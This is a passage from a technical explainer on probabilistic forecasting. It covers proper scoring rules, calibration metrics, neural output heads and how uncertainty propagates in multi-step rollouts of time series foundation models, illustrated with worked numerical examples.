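A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, when outcomes are drawn from *G*, only a forecast of *G* minimizes the expected score. A forecaster who wants a low score then has no reason to report anything but their actual beliefs.

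Reasonable-looking rules can fail this condition. Suppose a forecast's score is the density it gives to the outcome. If outcomes come from N(0, 1), reporting that distribution scores 0.282 on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a uniform forecast on a narrow interval around zero scores higher. A uniform forecast from −0.5 to 0.5, for instance, averages 0.383, even though it gives zero probability to values that occur 62% of the time.

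Taking the logarithm of the density repairs the rule. The logarithmic score is

LogS(*F*, *y*) = −log *f*(*y*),

where *f* is the density of *F*. It depends only on the density at the outcome, so a forecast gets no credit for putting probability close by. The penalty has no upper limit, and a single outcome that the forecast treated as impossible makes the average infinite. There is also a loophole when data come in whole numbers, as sales do. A forecaster can put an extremely tall, thin spike of density on each whole number and lower the score almost without limit. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a forecasting competition in 2005. Scoring the probabilities of the whole numbers, instead of densities, closes the loophole.

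The pinball loss, the simplest of the losses that are consistent for a quantile, scores a forecast *q* of the quantile at level τ:

*L*<sub>τ</sub>(*q*, *y*) = (τ − **1**(*y* < *q*))(*y* − *q*),

where **1**(*y* < *q*) is 1 if the outcome is below the forecast and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.8 it is one fifth of the retailer's cost, so a forecast that is too low costs four times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

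The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution:

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**(*x* ≥ *y*))² d*x*.

For every threshold *x*, the forecast gives a probability *F*(*x*) that the outcome will be no higher than *x*, and the outcome then is or isn't. The CRPS squares the gap between the probability and the result, which is 1 or 0, and adds up the squares over all thresholds. There are two other ways to write it:

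CRPS(*F*, *y*) = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′| = 2 ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *L*<sub>τ</sub>(*F*<sup>−1</sup>(τ), *y*) dτ,

where *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from *F*. The middle expression is convenient for models that produce samples. The one on the right shows that the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. The score has the same unit as the data, and for a point prediction it equals the absolute error, so it allows a direct comparison between a single number and a distribution. If the sandwich shop's full distribution is right, its expected CRPS is 11.3 sandwiches, compared with 16.5 for the median alone.

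Unlike coverage, the CRPS distinguishes the four simulated forecasters. Gneiting and colleagues report averages of 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused one and 0.78 for the climatological one. The logarithmic score ranks them in the same order. Such comparisons are fair only when all forecasters are scored on the same cases, because calm weather is easier to predict than a storm, whatever the method.

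### Why a good score doesn't establish calibration

Suppose outcomes come from N(0, 1) and a forecaster predicts N(0, *s*²). The difference between a forecast draw and an outcome then has variance 1 + *s*², and the difference between two forecast draws has variance 2*s*². Since the average absolute value of a bell-shaped variable centered at zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, the expected CRPS is

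√(2(1 + *s*²)/π) − *s*/√π.

| Forecast | Coverage of 90% interval | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), the truth | 90% | 0.564 | 1.42 |
| N(0, 0.5²) | 59% | 0.610 | 2.23 |
| N(0, 2²) | 99.9% | 0.656 | 1.74 |
| The point 0 | 0% | 0.798 | infinite |

Both scores are proper, so the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty under each. But the forecast with half the true standard deviation has a CRPS only 8% higher, although its 90% interval misses 41% of outcomes instead of 10%. The difference is small because the CRPS gives every quantile level equal weight, and this forecast has the correct median and fairly small errors near it. At the 95% quantile alone, its expected pinball loss is 52% higher than the true distribution's. Propriety doesn't determine how the flawed forecasts rank against each other. The one that is too narrow scores better than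 the one that is too wide under the CRPS, but worse under the logarithmic score.

In practice nobody knows what the true distribution would score, so an average CRPS of 0.610 is hard to interpret by itself. Comparing models can also mislead, because a poorly calibrated model with better information can score better than a calibrated one. In the simulation above, a forecaster who observes μ but predicts N(μ, 0.5²) has an expected CRPS of 0.610, while the calibrated climatological forecaster has 0.798. A forecaster who observes μ and reports it as a point prediction, with no uncertainty, also has an expected CRPS of 0.798.

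*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from blood glucose readings. Sensors recorded the glucose levels of 16 people every five minutes, and seven models predicted the next 64 readings, a little over five hours. The weighted quantile loss, which adds up the pinball losses at nine levels and divides by the size of the data, is used in place of the CRPS when a model gives only quantiles. The paper measures calibration separately with the probabilistic calibration error (PCE). This is the average, over levels from 10% to 90%, of the absolute difference between the level and the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile. The PCE ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the forecast N(0, 0.5²) in the table has a PCE of about 0.10.

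Choosing the model with the best quantile loss would have meant choosing the worst calibrated of the seven. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had the best quantile loss, 56.26, but the worst PCE, 0.141. TiRex, a time series foundation model, had the second-best quantile loss, 56.56, and the best PCE, 0.031. ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as TiRex's. Intervals meant to contain 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of outcomes should contain 50% on average, but ARIMA's contained 78% and TiRex's 53%.

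ARIMA's lead on the loss is only about 0.5%, which with 16 people is close to a tie, yet the two models differed more than fourfold in calibration error. ARIMA's median forecasts were the second most accurate, after TiRex's, and Adler and colleagues find that the quantile loss often follows the accuracy of the median closely. They treat this as a defect of the loss, which seems too harsh, because a proper score is supposed to combine calibration with sharpness. The mistake is to read it as a measure of calibration alone. Calibration matters to someone who sets an alarm to go off if glucose falls below the predicted 10% quantile. With intervals as wide as ARIMA's, the alarm would probably go off much less often than one time in ten. Besher and colleagues advise reporting a proper score together with PIT values, coverage or interval widths.

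### Errors that cancel

The PCE in the glucose study combines all 64 future steps before comparing frequencies with levels, so intervals that are too wide at some steps can hide others that are too narrow. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) defines a series of stricter errors that leave less room for cancellation. Let *q*<sub>h,τ</sub> be the predicted quantile at level τ for step *h*, and let *Y*<sub>h</sub> be the outcome at that step. The signed error is

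*r*<sub>h,τ</sub> = P(*Y*<sub>h</sub> ≤ *q*<sub>h,τ</sub>) − τ.

The pooled error, PCE<sub>pool</sub>, averages *r*<sub>h,τ</sub> over the steps, takes the absolute value, and then averages over the levels. The horizon-wise error, PCE<sub>avg</sub>, takes the absolute value at each step before averaging. The quantile-conditioned error, QCE<sub>avg</sub>, also separates forecasts by the value they predict. At each step and level it is

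E|P(*Y*<sub>h</sub> ≤ *q*<sub>h,τ</sub> | *q*<sub>h,τ</sub>) − τ|,

averaged over steps and levels. For it to be zero, 90% of outcomes must fall below the predicted 90% quantile on the days when that quantile is 40 sandwiches, and also on the days when it is 80. The three errors always have the same order:

PCE<sub>pool</sub> ≤ PCE<sub>avg</sub> ≤ QCE<sub>avg</sub>.

Both inequalities follow from the fact that the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Applying this to the steps gives |average of *r*<sub>h,τ</sub>| ≤ average of |*r*<sub>h,τ</sub>|, which is the left inequality. For the right inequality, let *C* be the conditional probability P(*Y*<sub>h</sub> ≤ *q*<sub>h,τ</sub> | *q*<sub>h,τ</sub>). Averaging *C* over the model's predicted values gives the unconditional probability, so *r*<sub>h,τ</sub> = E[*C* − τ]. Therefore |*r*<sub>h,τ</sub>|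 = |E[*C* − τ]| ≤ E|*C* − τ|, and averaging over steps and levels completes the proof.

A model that ignores how uncertainty grows with the horizon can have a pooled error of zero. Suppose it predicts demand for the next two days and gives both days a bell curve with the correct mean and a standard deviation of 10. The true standard deviations are 6.24 for the first day and 14 for the second. The table gives the share of outcomes below three predicted quantiles:

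| Predicted quantile | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Second day | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Both days pooled | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The pooled error over these three levels is zero. The horizon-wise error is (8 + 0 + 8)/3, or 5.3 percentage points, on each day. The 80% interval contains 96% of outcomes on the first day and 64% on the second, so an owner relying on it would keep too much in reserve for the first day and too little for the second. With all nine levels from 10% to 90%, the errors no longer cancel exactly, but the pooled error is still only about 1 point, compared with 6.5 for the horizon-wise error.

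The same cancellation can happen within a single step. If 98% of outcomes fall below the predicted 90% quantile on quiet days and 82% on equally common busy days, the horizon-wise error at that level is zero, but the quantile-conditioned error is 8 points. The study found this kind of pattern in real forecasts, including a model whose 10% quantile for air pollution was too high when it predicted peaks.

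A forecast can have a quantile-conditioned error of zero and still be uninformative. The climatological forecaster predicts the same quantiles every time, so separating its forecasts by predicted value changes nothing, and the error stays at zero. Detecting that these forecasts are uninformative requires measuring sharpness or using a proper score. Quantile-conditioned errors also treat each step separately, so judging whether a forecast captures the dependence between steps requires scores for whole paths.

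Stricter calibration errors are harder to estimate because dividing the data leaves fewer cases in each group. With 50 independent forecasts, a perfectly calibrated model will appear to be off by 3.3 percentage points on average at the 90% quantile. With those forecasts split into five groups of ten, the average apparent error within a group rises to 7 points. This difference comes entirely from chance, so *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tests whether each gap between its errors is larger than chance would produce. Its estimate of the quantile-conditioned error assumes that coverage never falls as the predicted value rises. When coverage does fall, the estimate can be far too low. In one of the paper's examples, the true error at the median is 0.5, the largest possible, but the estimate is zero even with unlimited data.

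## Can the output layer alone supply the distribution?

To return a distribution instead of a single value, a network needs a different output head and a loss that scores the whole distribution. The other layers can stay the same. The head may output the parameters of a curve, the probabilities of a set of bins, or a set of quantiles, and each can fail in a different way.

### A curve with learned parameters

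The simplest parametric head returns the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a bell curve, or Gaussian. The mean can be any number, so the layer outputs it directly. The standard deviation must be positive, so the layer passes its other output, *a*, through a function such as softplus, log(1 + e<sup>a</sup>). Training then minimizes the logarithmic score of the outcome *y*, which, apart from a constant, is

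*L* = log σ + (*y* − μ)²/(2σ²).

Suppose the sandwich shop's model predicts a mean of 38.5 and customers ask for 60. With σ = 21, the loss is 3.57. It rises to 6.66 with σ = 7, because the outcome is then about three standard deviations from the mean, and to 4.16 with σ = 60, because the log σ term penalizes wide curves. Over many days, minimizing the loss pushes σ toward the typical size of the errors that follow similar histories.

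The head can't learn any other shape, though. A bell curve with the shop's true mean and standard deviation gives a 3% probability to negative demand, and it peaks near 38.5, where demand rarely falls. Designers can choose a different curve, such as the Student-t distribution that the foundation model Lag-Llama uses, which has heavier tails but still only one peak. A bell curve gives odds of about one in 1.7 million to an outcome at least five standard deviations from the mean, while a Student-t with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation gives about one in 300, so one extreme day distorts the fit much less.

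Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, removed that limit. His concern was problems with several correct answers, such as finding joint angles that put a robot's hand in a given place, where the average of two correct answers may be wrong. His head returns the weights, means and standard deviations of *m* bell curves, and the predicted density is their weighted sum:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>j</sub> π<sub>j</sub>(*x*) N(*y*; μ<sub>j</sub>(*x*), σ<sub>j</sub>(*x*)²).

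A softmax function exponentiates the raw outputs and divides each result by their total, so the weights π<sub>j</sub> are positive and add up to one. The loss is −log *p*(*y* | *x*). With enough components and a large enough network, the mixture can approximate any conditional density.

The components specialize during training because each one learns mostly from the outcomes for which it already supplies most of the density. Suppose two equally weighted components have means of −0.5 and +0.5, both with σ = 0.5, and the outcome is +1. The right-hand component supplies 98% of the density there, so it receives 98% of the weight in the update and moves toward +1. An outcome of −1 likewise moves the left-hand component toward −1. Training can also become unstable. If one component's mean lands exactly on a training outcome, shrinking its σ raises the density there without limit, while the other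 components keep the loss finite at the other outcomes.

Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, attached a mixture head to an LSTM and trained it on pen movements from 221 writers. At each step, the network used 121 outputs to predict the next pen offset as a mixture of 20 two-dimensional bell curves and, separately, the probability that the pen would leave the board. The predicted distributions were narrow within a stroke but spread out at the end of one, where different mixture components received most of the weight. Graves found it vital to clip the gradients, which means capping their size, and some networks still had numerical problems late in training.

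His results also show that a network's predicted distribution can improve while its squared error barely changes. Using three hidden layers instead of one improved the logarithmic score by 15.3 nats (units of natural logarithm) per line of handwriting, and adding noise to the weights during training improved it by another 16.7. The squared error went from 0.40 to 0.41.

Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, applied parametric heads to retail forecasting at Amazon, training one LSTM on up to half a million products. For sales counts, they replaced the normal distribution with a negative binomial, which covers only non-negative integers and has variance μ + αμ², where the network predicts both μ and α. For a product with mean sales of 1 per week and α = 1, the negative binomial assigns a 50% probability to zero sales, while a normal distribution with the same mean and variance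 assigns a 24% probability to negative sales.

On monthly sales of 1,046 car parts, a recurrent network with a Gaussian head had a quantile loss 19% higher than the best earlier method's, while one with a negative binomial head had a loss 1% lower than that method's. The gap between the heads was smaller on two sets of Amazon sales. The comparison may understate the benefit of the negative binomial because, of these two networks, only the Gaussian one rescaled its data to account for differences in sales volume between products. DeepAR, which combined the negative binomial with rescaling and more frequent training on popular products, beat the earlier methods by 6% to 23%.

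### How a large variance can slow learning

Training moves each output against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that output. In the Gaussian loss, log σ doesn't depend on μ, and the derivative of (*y* − μ)² is 2(μ − *y*), so

∂*L*/∂μ = (μ − *y*)/σ².

Under squared error, the corresponding gradient is just μ − *y*, up to a constant. The Gaussian loss therefore divides each example's pull on the mean by the variance the network predicts for that example. If the variance reflects real noise, this is sensible, since noisy examples say less about the mean. But early in training, an error may be large only because the network hasn't learned the pattern yet. The gradient for the variance,

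∂*L*/∂σ² = (σ² − (*y* − μ)²)/(2σ⁴),

is zero when σ² equals the squared error, so the network can lower its loss by widening the curve around a bad mean. The table shows the size of the pull on the mean once σ has grown or shrunk to match the error:

| | Error | σ | Squared error | Gaussian loss | β-NLL, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-fitted example | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Badly fitted example | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

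Under the Gaussian loss, the badly fitted example produces a gradient a hundred times smaller than the well-fitted one, so the network keeps refining what it already predicts well. The true mean still minimizes the expected loss, but training may take an extremely long time to reach it. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022), Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues trained a small network on a sine wave with almost no noise. The network fitted the wave in about 100,000 updates with squared error, but still missed part of it after ten million with the Gaussian loss.

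Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ<sup>2β</sup> and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient with respect to the mean becomes (μ − *y*)/σ<sup>2−2β</sup>. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary Gaussian loss, and β = 1 trains the mean as squared error would. Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5. In a task that required predicting how a robot's actions move an object, this reduced the error of the mean from 0.00163 to 0.00096, compared with 0.00103 for squared error, and also improved the likelihood. A Student-t head had an even better likelihood but a less accurate mean.

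Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, train the mean exactly as under squared error and stop the variance's gradient from reaching the layers that the two outputs share. The mean is then provably as accurate as that of a network without a variance output. This version had the lowest error, or tied for it, on all 11 public datasets tested, while ordinary Gaussian training did so on only one. The drawback is that the mean cannot benefit from learning the variance, although β-NLL sometimes produced better means than squared error did.

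A calibration check may not reveal the problem, because a model with a poor mean can still be well calibrated if the distribution around that mean is suitably wide. On a dataset of Boston house prices, ordinary Gaussian training had a 23% larger error than the faithful version but a smaller calibration error.

*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem when it compared these losses on molecules, photographs and tables of data. The ordinary Gaussian loss gave means about as accurate as the others. When predicting people's ages from photographs, a network trained with it was off by 4.86 years on average, compared with 4.88 for a network that didn't predict a variance for each photograph. But its predicted variances were too small. A large network can memorize its training data, noise included, so its training errors approach zero. The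 variance gradient is then 1/(2σ²), which is always positive and grows as σ shrinks, so the predicted variance falls toward zero increasingly fast. The network often still ranked cases correctly from less to more uncertain, and multiplying all its variances by one factor, chosen with data kept out of training, largely restored the scale.

Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the likelihood on held-out data was best, before the mean had finished learning. Early stopping can't explain the sine wave result, because the small network failed to learn the wave in ten million updates. The size of the network probably matters more. Seitzer and colleagues saw better fits with larger networks, and a network that eventually fits every training example leaves no region with permanently large errors. Few of these experiments involved sequences, so it is less certain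 how often either problem affects forecasters.

Training the mean first and fitting the variance afterward on held-out data can avoid both problems, an approach that dates back to Nix and Weigend in 1994. Jordahn and colleagues add small linear variance heads to several layers of a finished network and average the resulting curves. For one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough for this method to outperform networks that learned the mean and variance together.

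### Sorting values into bins

A language model assigns a probability to each word in a fixed vocabulary. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) applied the same design to numbers. The model, now usually called Chronos-T5, divides a series by its average absolute value *s* and replaces each scaled value with the number of the bin it falls into. The output layer returns one probability per bin, and if the outcome falls into bin *k*, the loss is the cross-entropy, −log *p*<sub>k</sub>. To produce a forecast, the model draws a bin at random according to these probabilities and multiplies the bin's center by *s*.

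This design doesn't favor one peak over two, or symmetry over skew, which helps a model that has to forecast unfamiliar series. The loss is the logarithmic score applied to probabilities, so it is proper, and unlike a mixture's loss, it can't fall without limit.

Cross-entropy, like the logarithmic score for densities, ignores how far the predicted values are from the outcome. Suppose the outcome is 40, and two forecasts both give that bin a probability of 10%. One puts the other 90% on 41, and the other puts it on 400. Both have a cross-entropy of 2.30, but their CRPS values are 0.81 and 292. Ansari and colleagues rely on the network to learn from the training data which bins are neighbors, and they suggest that a loss that accounts for the order of the bins might suit the task better.

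The bins also limit resolution and range. According to *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), the default bins run from about −15*s* to 15*s*, and with *B* bins their centers are 30*s*/(*B* − 1) apart. With 4,001 bins, the spacing is 0.0075*s*. For the sandwich shop, that is about 0.3 sandwiches, which is fine enough. But air pressure stays near 1,000 hectopascals, so its bin centers are 7.5 hectopascals apart, and the model may not register a drop of 5 that signals a change in the weather. The range is too narrow for a spare part that sells 100 units once every 50 weeks. Its average is 2 units a week, so the highest value the model can represent is about 30. The model can't predict another sale of 100, and it treats past ones as sales of about 30.

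*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) attributes part of Chronos models' error on volatile trading days to coarse bins in the tails. This seems doubtful because evenly spaced bins are as narrow in the tails as in the center, and only returns more than 15 times the average absolute return lose extra precision. The paper also applies this explanation to Chronos-2, which has a quantile head instead of output bins.

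### Predicting several quantiles

A quantile head predicts one quantile for each of several levels, often 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The loss is the sum of the pinball losses at those levels. At the 90% level, each outcome above the predicted quantile contributes a gradient of size 0.9 that pushes the prediction up, and each outcome below it contributes a gradient of size 0.1 that pushes the prediction down. These gradients don't depend on the size of the error or on a predicted variance, so a wide forecast can't shrink them as it can under the Gaussian loss.

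Quantile heads have become popular in time series foundation models. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* lists Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex among the models that use them. Earlier Chronos models used bins, and Moirai switched from mixtures to quantiles with version 2.0.

One difficulty is that separate outputs can cross. If the head returns 50 for the 80% quantile and 48 for the 90% quantile, the forecast implies a probability of −10% for the range between 48 and 50. True quantiles never do this, but estimates can, especially where the quantiles lie close together or the training data are sparse. Sorting the outputs fixes the order and always improves the score. The pinball loss can be written as

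*L*<sub>τ</sub>(*q*, *y*) = τ(*y* − *q*) + max(*q* − *y*, 0).

Swapping two predicted values leaves the sum of the second terms unchanged. The sum of the first terms falls by the difference between the levels times the difference between the values, here 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, whatever the outcome. A designer can also prevent crossing by having the network predict the lowest quantile and the positive steps from each quantile to the next. Neither fix guarantees that the quantiles are accurate.

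The other difficulty is that the quantiles don't describe the tails. With levels from 10% to 90%, a fifth of outcomes fall outside the outermost quantiles, and the forecast doesn't show how far outside. Two products could have the same demand distribution up to the 90% quantile, at 70 units, while the top tenth of outcomes averages 75 units for one and 700 for the other. Their mean demand would differ by 62.5 units, yet a perfect quantile head would return identical forecasts. Adding levels such as 99% helps, but few training examples lie that far out, and describing outcomes beyond the last level still requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

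### Four forecasts at the fork

The fork in the road, where half of the vehicles go to +1 and half to −1, shows how much the choice of head matters. Suppose the vehicles on each road vary around its center with a standard deviation of 0.1. A vehicle is then unlikely to be within 0.5 of the midpoint, which is open ground. Suppose also that training has found the best setting for each head.

| Head | Forecast | Probability within 0.5 of the midpoint |
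|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Mean 0, standard deviation 1.005 | 38% |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | Half at −1, half at +1, each with standard deviation 0.1 | almost 0% |
| Bins 0.1 wide | Two groups of bins, around −1 and +1 | almost 0% |
| Nine quantiles, joined by straight lines | Four from −1.08 to −0.92, one at 0, four from 0.92 to 1.08 | 11% |

The Gaussian head has the right mean and variance, but its 50% interval, from −0.68 to 0.68, contains almost no vehicles, and its 90% interval contains all of them. The nine quantiles are all correct, and their clustering suggests two roads. The 11% comes from the straight lines between them, because nine quantiles are not enough to show that the gap around the median is empty. The median could also lie almost anywhere in that gap, as it could under absolute error.

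The mixture matches the true distribution because it has the right number of components. At a junction with three roads, a two-component mixture would have to stretch a component to cover the third road or leave that road out. Bins don't require guessing the number of roads, but Chronos-style scaling could make their range too narrow for the two-road example. If the vehicle has stayed within a few hundredths of the center line so far, with *s* = 0.02, the bins end at ±0.3 and the model can't represent either road.

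These are ideal fits, and trained heads may fall short of them in different ways. Published forecasting models also differ in architecture and training data, so Adler and colleagues compared heads by swapping them on the same network.

### Dependence between steps and doubt about the network

Even a perfect distribution for each step doesn't specify how the steps depend on one another. If demand has a standard deviation of 10 on each day of a week, the weekly total has a standard deviation of 26 when the days are independent and 70 when they are perfectly correlated, even though the daily distributions are the same in both cases. At the fork, a separate two-peaked forecast for each second doesn't rule out a vehicle that jumps back and forth between the roads.

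Salinas and colleagues tested how much the links between weeks matter in sales forecasts. Their model, DeepAR, generates whole sequences of future sales. For each week, they shuffled the sampled values among the sequences, which destroyed the links between weeks but left each week's distribution, and therefore its calibration, unchanged. Forecasts of nine-week totals became worse, with a 10% higher loss at the 90% quantile.

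A head also gives only one distribution, from one set of trained weights. Its spread reflects whatever errors remained in the data used to fit it and can't separate noise from the network's own shortcomings. Stirn and colleagues showed this with networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Trained on clean images, the networks still predicted a substantial variance, mostly along edges that they couldn't place exactly. The researchers then trained a second network on images with added noise and recovered that noise by subtracting the first network's variance from the second's. This method requires noise-free data, which a shop owner doesn't have for last year's sales.

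Where there are no training data, the loss doesn't constrain the predicted spread. A classifier whose output changes smoothly must pass through 50%, and so be uncertain, somewhere between one class and the other. Jordahn and colleagues point out that a Gaussian head has no such constraint, since σ is a separate output and can stay small anywhere. If the sandwich shop has never opened on a Sunday, its model will still return a mean and a standard deviation for Sunday. Retraining the network from different random starting weights might give quite different values, and the owner can't tell this from a single forecast.

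## How does uncertainty carry over from one step to the next?

A shop owner who orders for the week needs a forecast for seven days, and the distribution for each day depends partly on what happens on the days before it. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, write the probability of a whole future path as a product of one-step predictions:

*p*(*y*<sub>T+1:T+h</sub> | *y*<sub>1:T</sub>) = ∏<sub>k=1</sub><sup>h</sup> *p*(*y*<sub>T+k</sub> | *y*<sub>1:T+k−1</sub>).

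This factorization is exact for any process. Each factor is the distribution of one value given everything before it, including earlier steps of the same future path. A network that gives the correct distribution for the next step from any history therefore determines, in principle, the distribution of paths of any length.

In the training data, all the earlier values are known, so the network can receive the true past at every step, which is called teacher forcing. When it forecasts, the prediction for Wednesday depends on Tuesday's demand, which isn't known yet, so the model uses its own output for Tuesday instead. This is called a rollout. *Spatio-temporal, multi-field deep learning of shock propagation in meso-structured media* (2025), for instance, trains a network to predict the next frame of a shock wave from five true frames. To forecast, the network starts with five true frames,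 then at each step replaces the oldest frame with its latest prediction, for up to 60 steps.

### Ten steps with a perfect model

Consider the process *y*<sub>t</sub> = 0.9*y*<sub>t−1</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>, where the noise ε<sub>t</sub> follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose a network has learned it perfectly. Its 90% interval for the next value is 0.9*y*<sub>T</sub> ± 1.645. Ten steps ahead, the old noise has shrunk but new noise has joined it at every step, so the variance is

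1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81⁹ = (1 − 0.81¹⁰)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.62.

The standard deviation is about 2.15, and the correct 90% interval is ±3.54 around the mean.

If the rollout feeds back only the mean, the network treats each predicted mean as though someone had observed it, and adds the noise of a single step. The interval stays at ±1.645:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.85 | 2.15 |
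| Coverage of the "90%" interval | 90% | 78% | 63% | 56% |

The predicted means are correct at every horizon and the one-step distribution is correct, so measuring point error or checking one-step calibration would not reveal the problem.

Sampling carries the uncertainty at each step into the next. The model draws a value from its one-step distribution, appends it to the history, draws the next value, and continues to step ten. Each path accumulates simulated noise from all ten steps in the same proportions as the real process, so the values at step ten have a standard deviation of 2.15 across paths. Sampling requires extra computation and introduces some sampling error. With 100 paths, the estimated 95% quantile, which should lie 3.54 above the mean, has a standard error of about 0.45.

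### Beyond one forward pass

Many time series foundation models predict a block of steps, such as 64, in one pass. The simplest way to forecast further is to append the predicted mean or median for each step to the history and run the model again. Adler and colleagues report that Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM do this. Each new block's prediction intervals then leave out the uncertainty from earlier blocks, as in the example above.

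*Moirai 2.0* (2025) describes a branching method in which the model predicts nine quantiles, and each quantile is added to its own copy of the history. Running the model on each of the nine copies produces 81 candidate values for every new step. The method pools these values, takes nine quantiles of the pool, and repeats.

Branching understates the spread. In the ten-step example, with one step per round, it gives an 80% interval of about ±1.45, while the correct interval is ±2.76. The narrower interval covers about 50% of outcomes, only slightly more than the 45% covered when the mean is fed back. Each round trims the tails because the 10% and 90% quantiles replace all the values beyond them. Nine equally weighted quantiles of a normal distribution have only 60% of its variance. Longer blocks reduce the number of rounds, but one branch then follows the 90% quantile through the entire block,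 as if every day of a week were exceptionally busy.

Toto, another foundation model, samples trajectories by appending random draws to the history instead of quantiles, and each trajectory keeps its own history to the end. A network can also predict every horizon directly, without a rollout, and learn the width of the ten-step distribution from ten-step errors. According to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), TTM-R3-PT works this way, while TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 reduce the number of rollout rounds by producing output blocks longer than their input blocks.

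Adler and colleagues tested how these choices affect calibration in 256-step forecasts. They ran Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 on product reviews, shop sales, blood glucose and crime reports, predicting 16 to 128 steps per pass. A forecast restarts 15 times at 16 steps per pass and once at 128. To see whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide, they averaged the shortfall in coverage over intervals meant to contain 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of outcomes.

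All of the rollouts were overconfident. With branching and 16 or 32 steps per pass, average coverage was often below 35% instead of 50%. Longer passes sharply reduced the overconfidence. Sampling 100 trajectories generally gave a lower calibration error than branching with the same pass length. Two models that needed no rollout, TiRex and YingLong, tended to be better calibrated and were neither clearly overconfident nor clearly underconfident. Their advantage may have other causes because they are different networks, but the effect of pass length within a single network is harder to attribute to other causes.

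Sampled trajectories were overconfident too, even though sampling was exact in the ten-step example. Adler and colleagues say this happens because small errors compound and because the models draw the steps within a block independently. Independent draws would do no harm in the process above, because only the last value of a block affects the next block. But suppose a model estimates the current level of sales from the average of the last 64 days. Independent highs and lows mostly cancel in that average, so it is nearly the same for every trajectory, and the model continues them too similarly.

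Even classical methods lose some coverage at later forecast steps. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared forecasters on simulated series with a horizon of 48 steps. Coverage of the 80% intervals from TimesFM-3, a newer version of TimesFM, fell from 78.8% over the first 12 steps to 76.0% over the last 24. For AutoARIMA, an automatic version of ARIMA, it fell from 76.0% to 72.0%. These drops are much smaller than the shortfalls in the rollouts.

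### How small errors grow

Suppose the network learns a coefficient of 0.95 instead of 0.9. Its expected squared error one step ahead rises by only 1.3%, which would be hard to notice. But the influence of past values fades too slowly in sampled paths, and after ten steps their standard deviation is 2.56 instead of 2.15. With a coefficient of 0.85, the standard deviation would be 1.86. A coefficient error of 0.05 can therefore make long-range intervals too wide or too narrow, depending on its direction.

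A network may also make larger errors during a rollout because its own outputs lead to inputs unlike any in the training data. Researchers call this mismatch between true inputs in training and generated inputs in use *exposure bias*. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho prove in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (2026) that one-step training can leave the rollout undetermined. Two networks can agree on every history in the data, and so have identical one-step errors, yet disagree on a history that only a rollout produces.

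In one constructed case, the same inputs have two different correct next values, depending on whether one of them was generated. Each value in a series repeats the one from three steps earlier, but the model receives only the last two. After two 1s, the next value is either 1 or −1, so the best prediction under squared error is 0. The model's window then holds a real 1 followed by a generated 0. The correct next value is 1, but in the real data, a 1 followed by a 0 is followed by −1. A model given only these numbers can't predict both correctly. Sampling 1 or −1 would avoid the artificial 0, but the older value that determines the answer would still be missing from the window.

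A common remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually replaces true inputs with the model's own predictions during training. Green and colleagues tested it on small networks that predicted 20 steps from a window of 20. It reduced rollout error by 3% to 11% on a simulated chaotic series, increased it by 4% to 7% on electricity transformer temperatures, and made no clear difference on weather data. Marking which inputs the model had generated changed the result on transformer temperatures to a 4% to 14% reduction in error, but on weather data, error in the early steps rose by 58% on average, with large differences between training runs.

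These networks made point predictions, so the tests don't show how the remedy affects intervals. The remedy may bias models that feed back random draws. If training on the ten-step process always replaced the latest value with a random draw from the correct distribution but kept the true next value as the target, the best coefficient would be 0.73 instead of 0.9. The draw and the target share a past but not the latest noise, so the network would underestimate how strongly each value depends on the one before. *Closing the Loop* (2026) leaves the forecaster unchanged and trains a separate component to estimate and correct its errors during the rollout, which is useful when retraining is too expensive or the weights are unavailable.

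### Correct days and a wrong total

Predicting every horizon directly avoids all of these problems, but it usually gives only the *marginal* distribution of each step, which describes that step by itself. The *joint* distribution also describes which values at different steps occur together.

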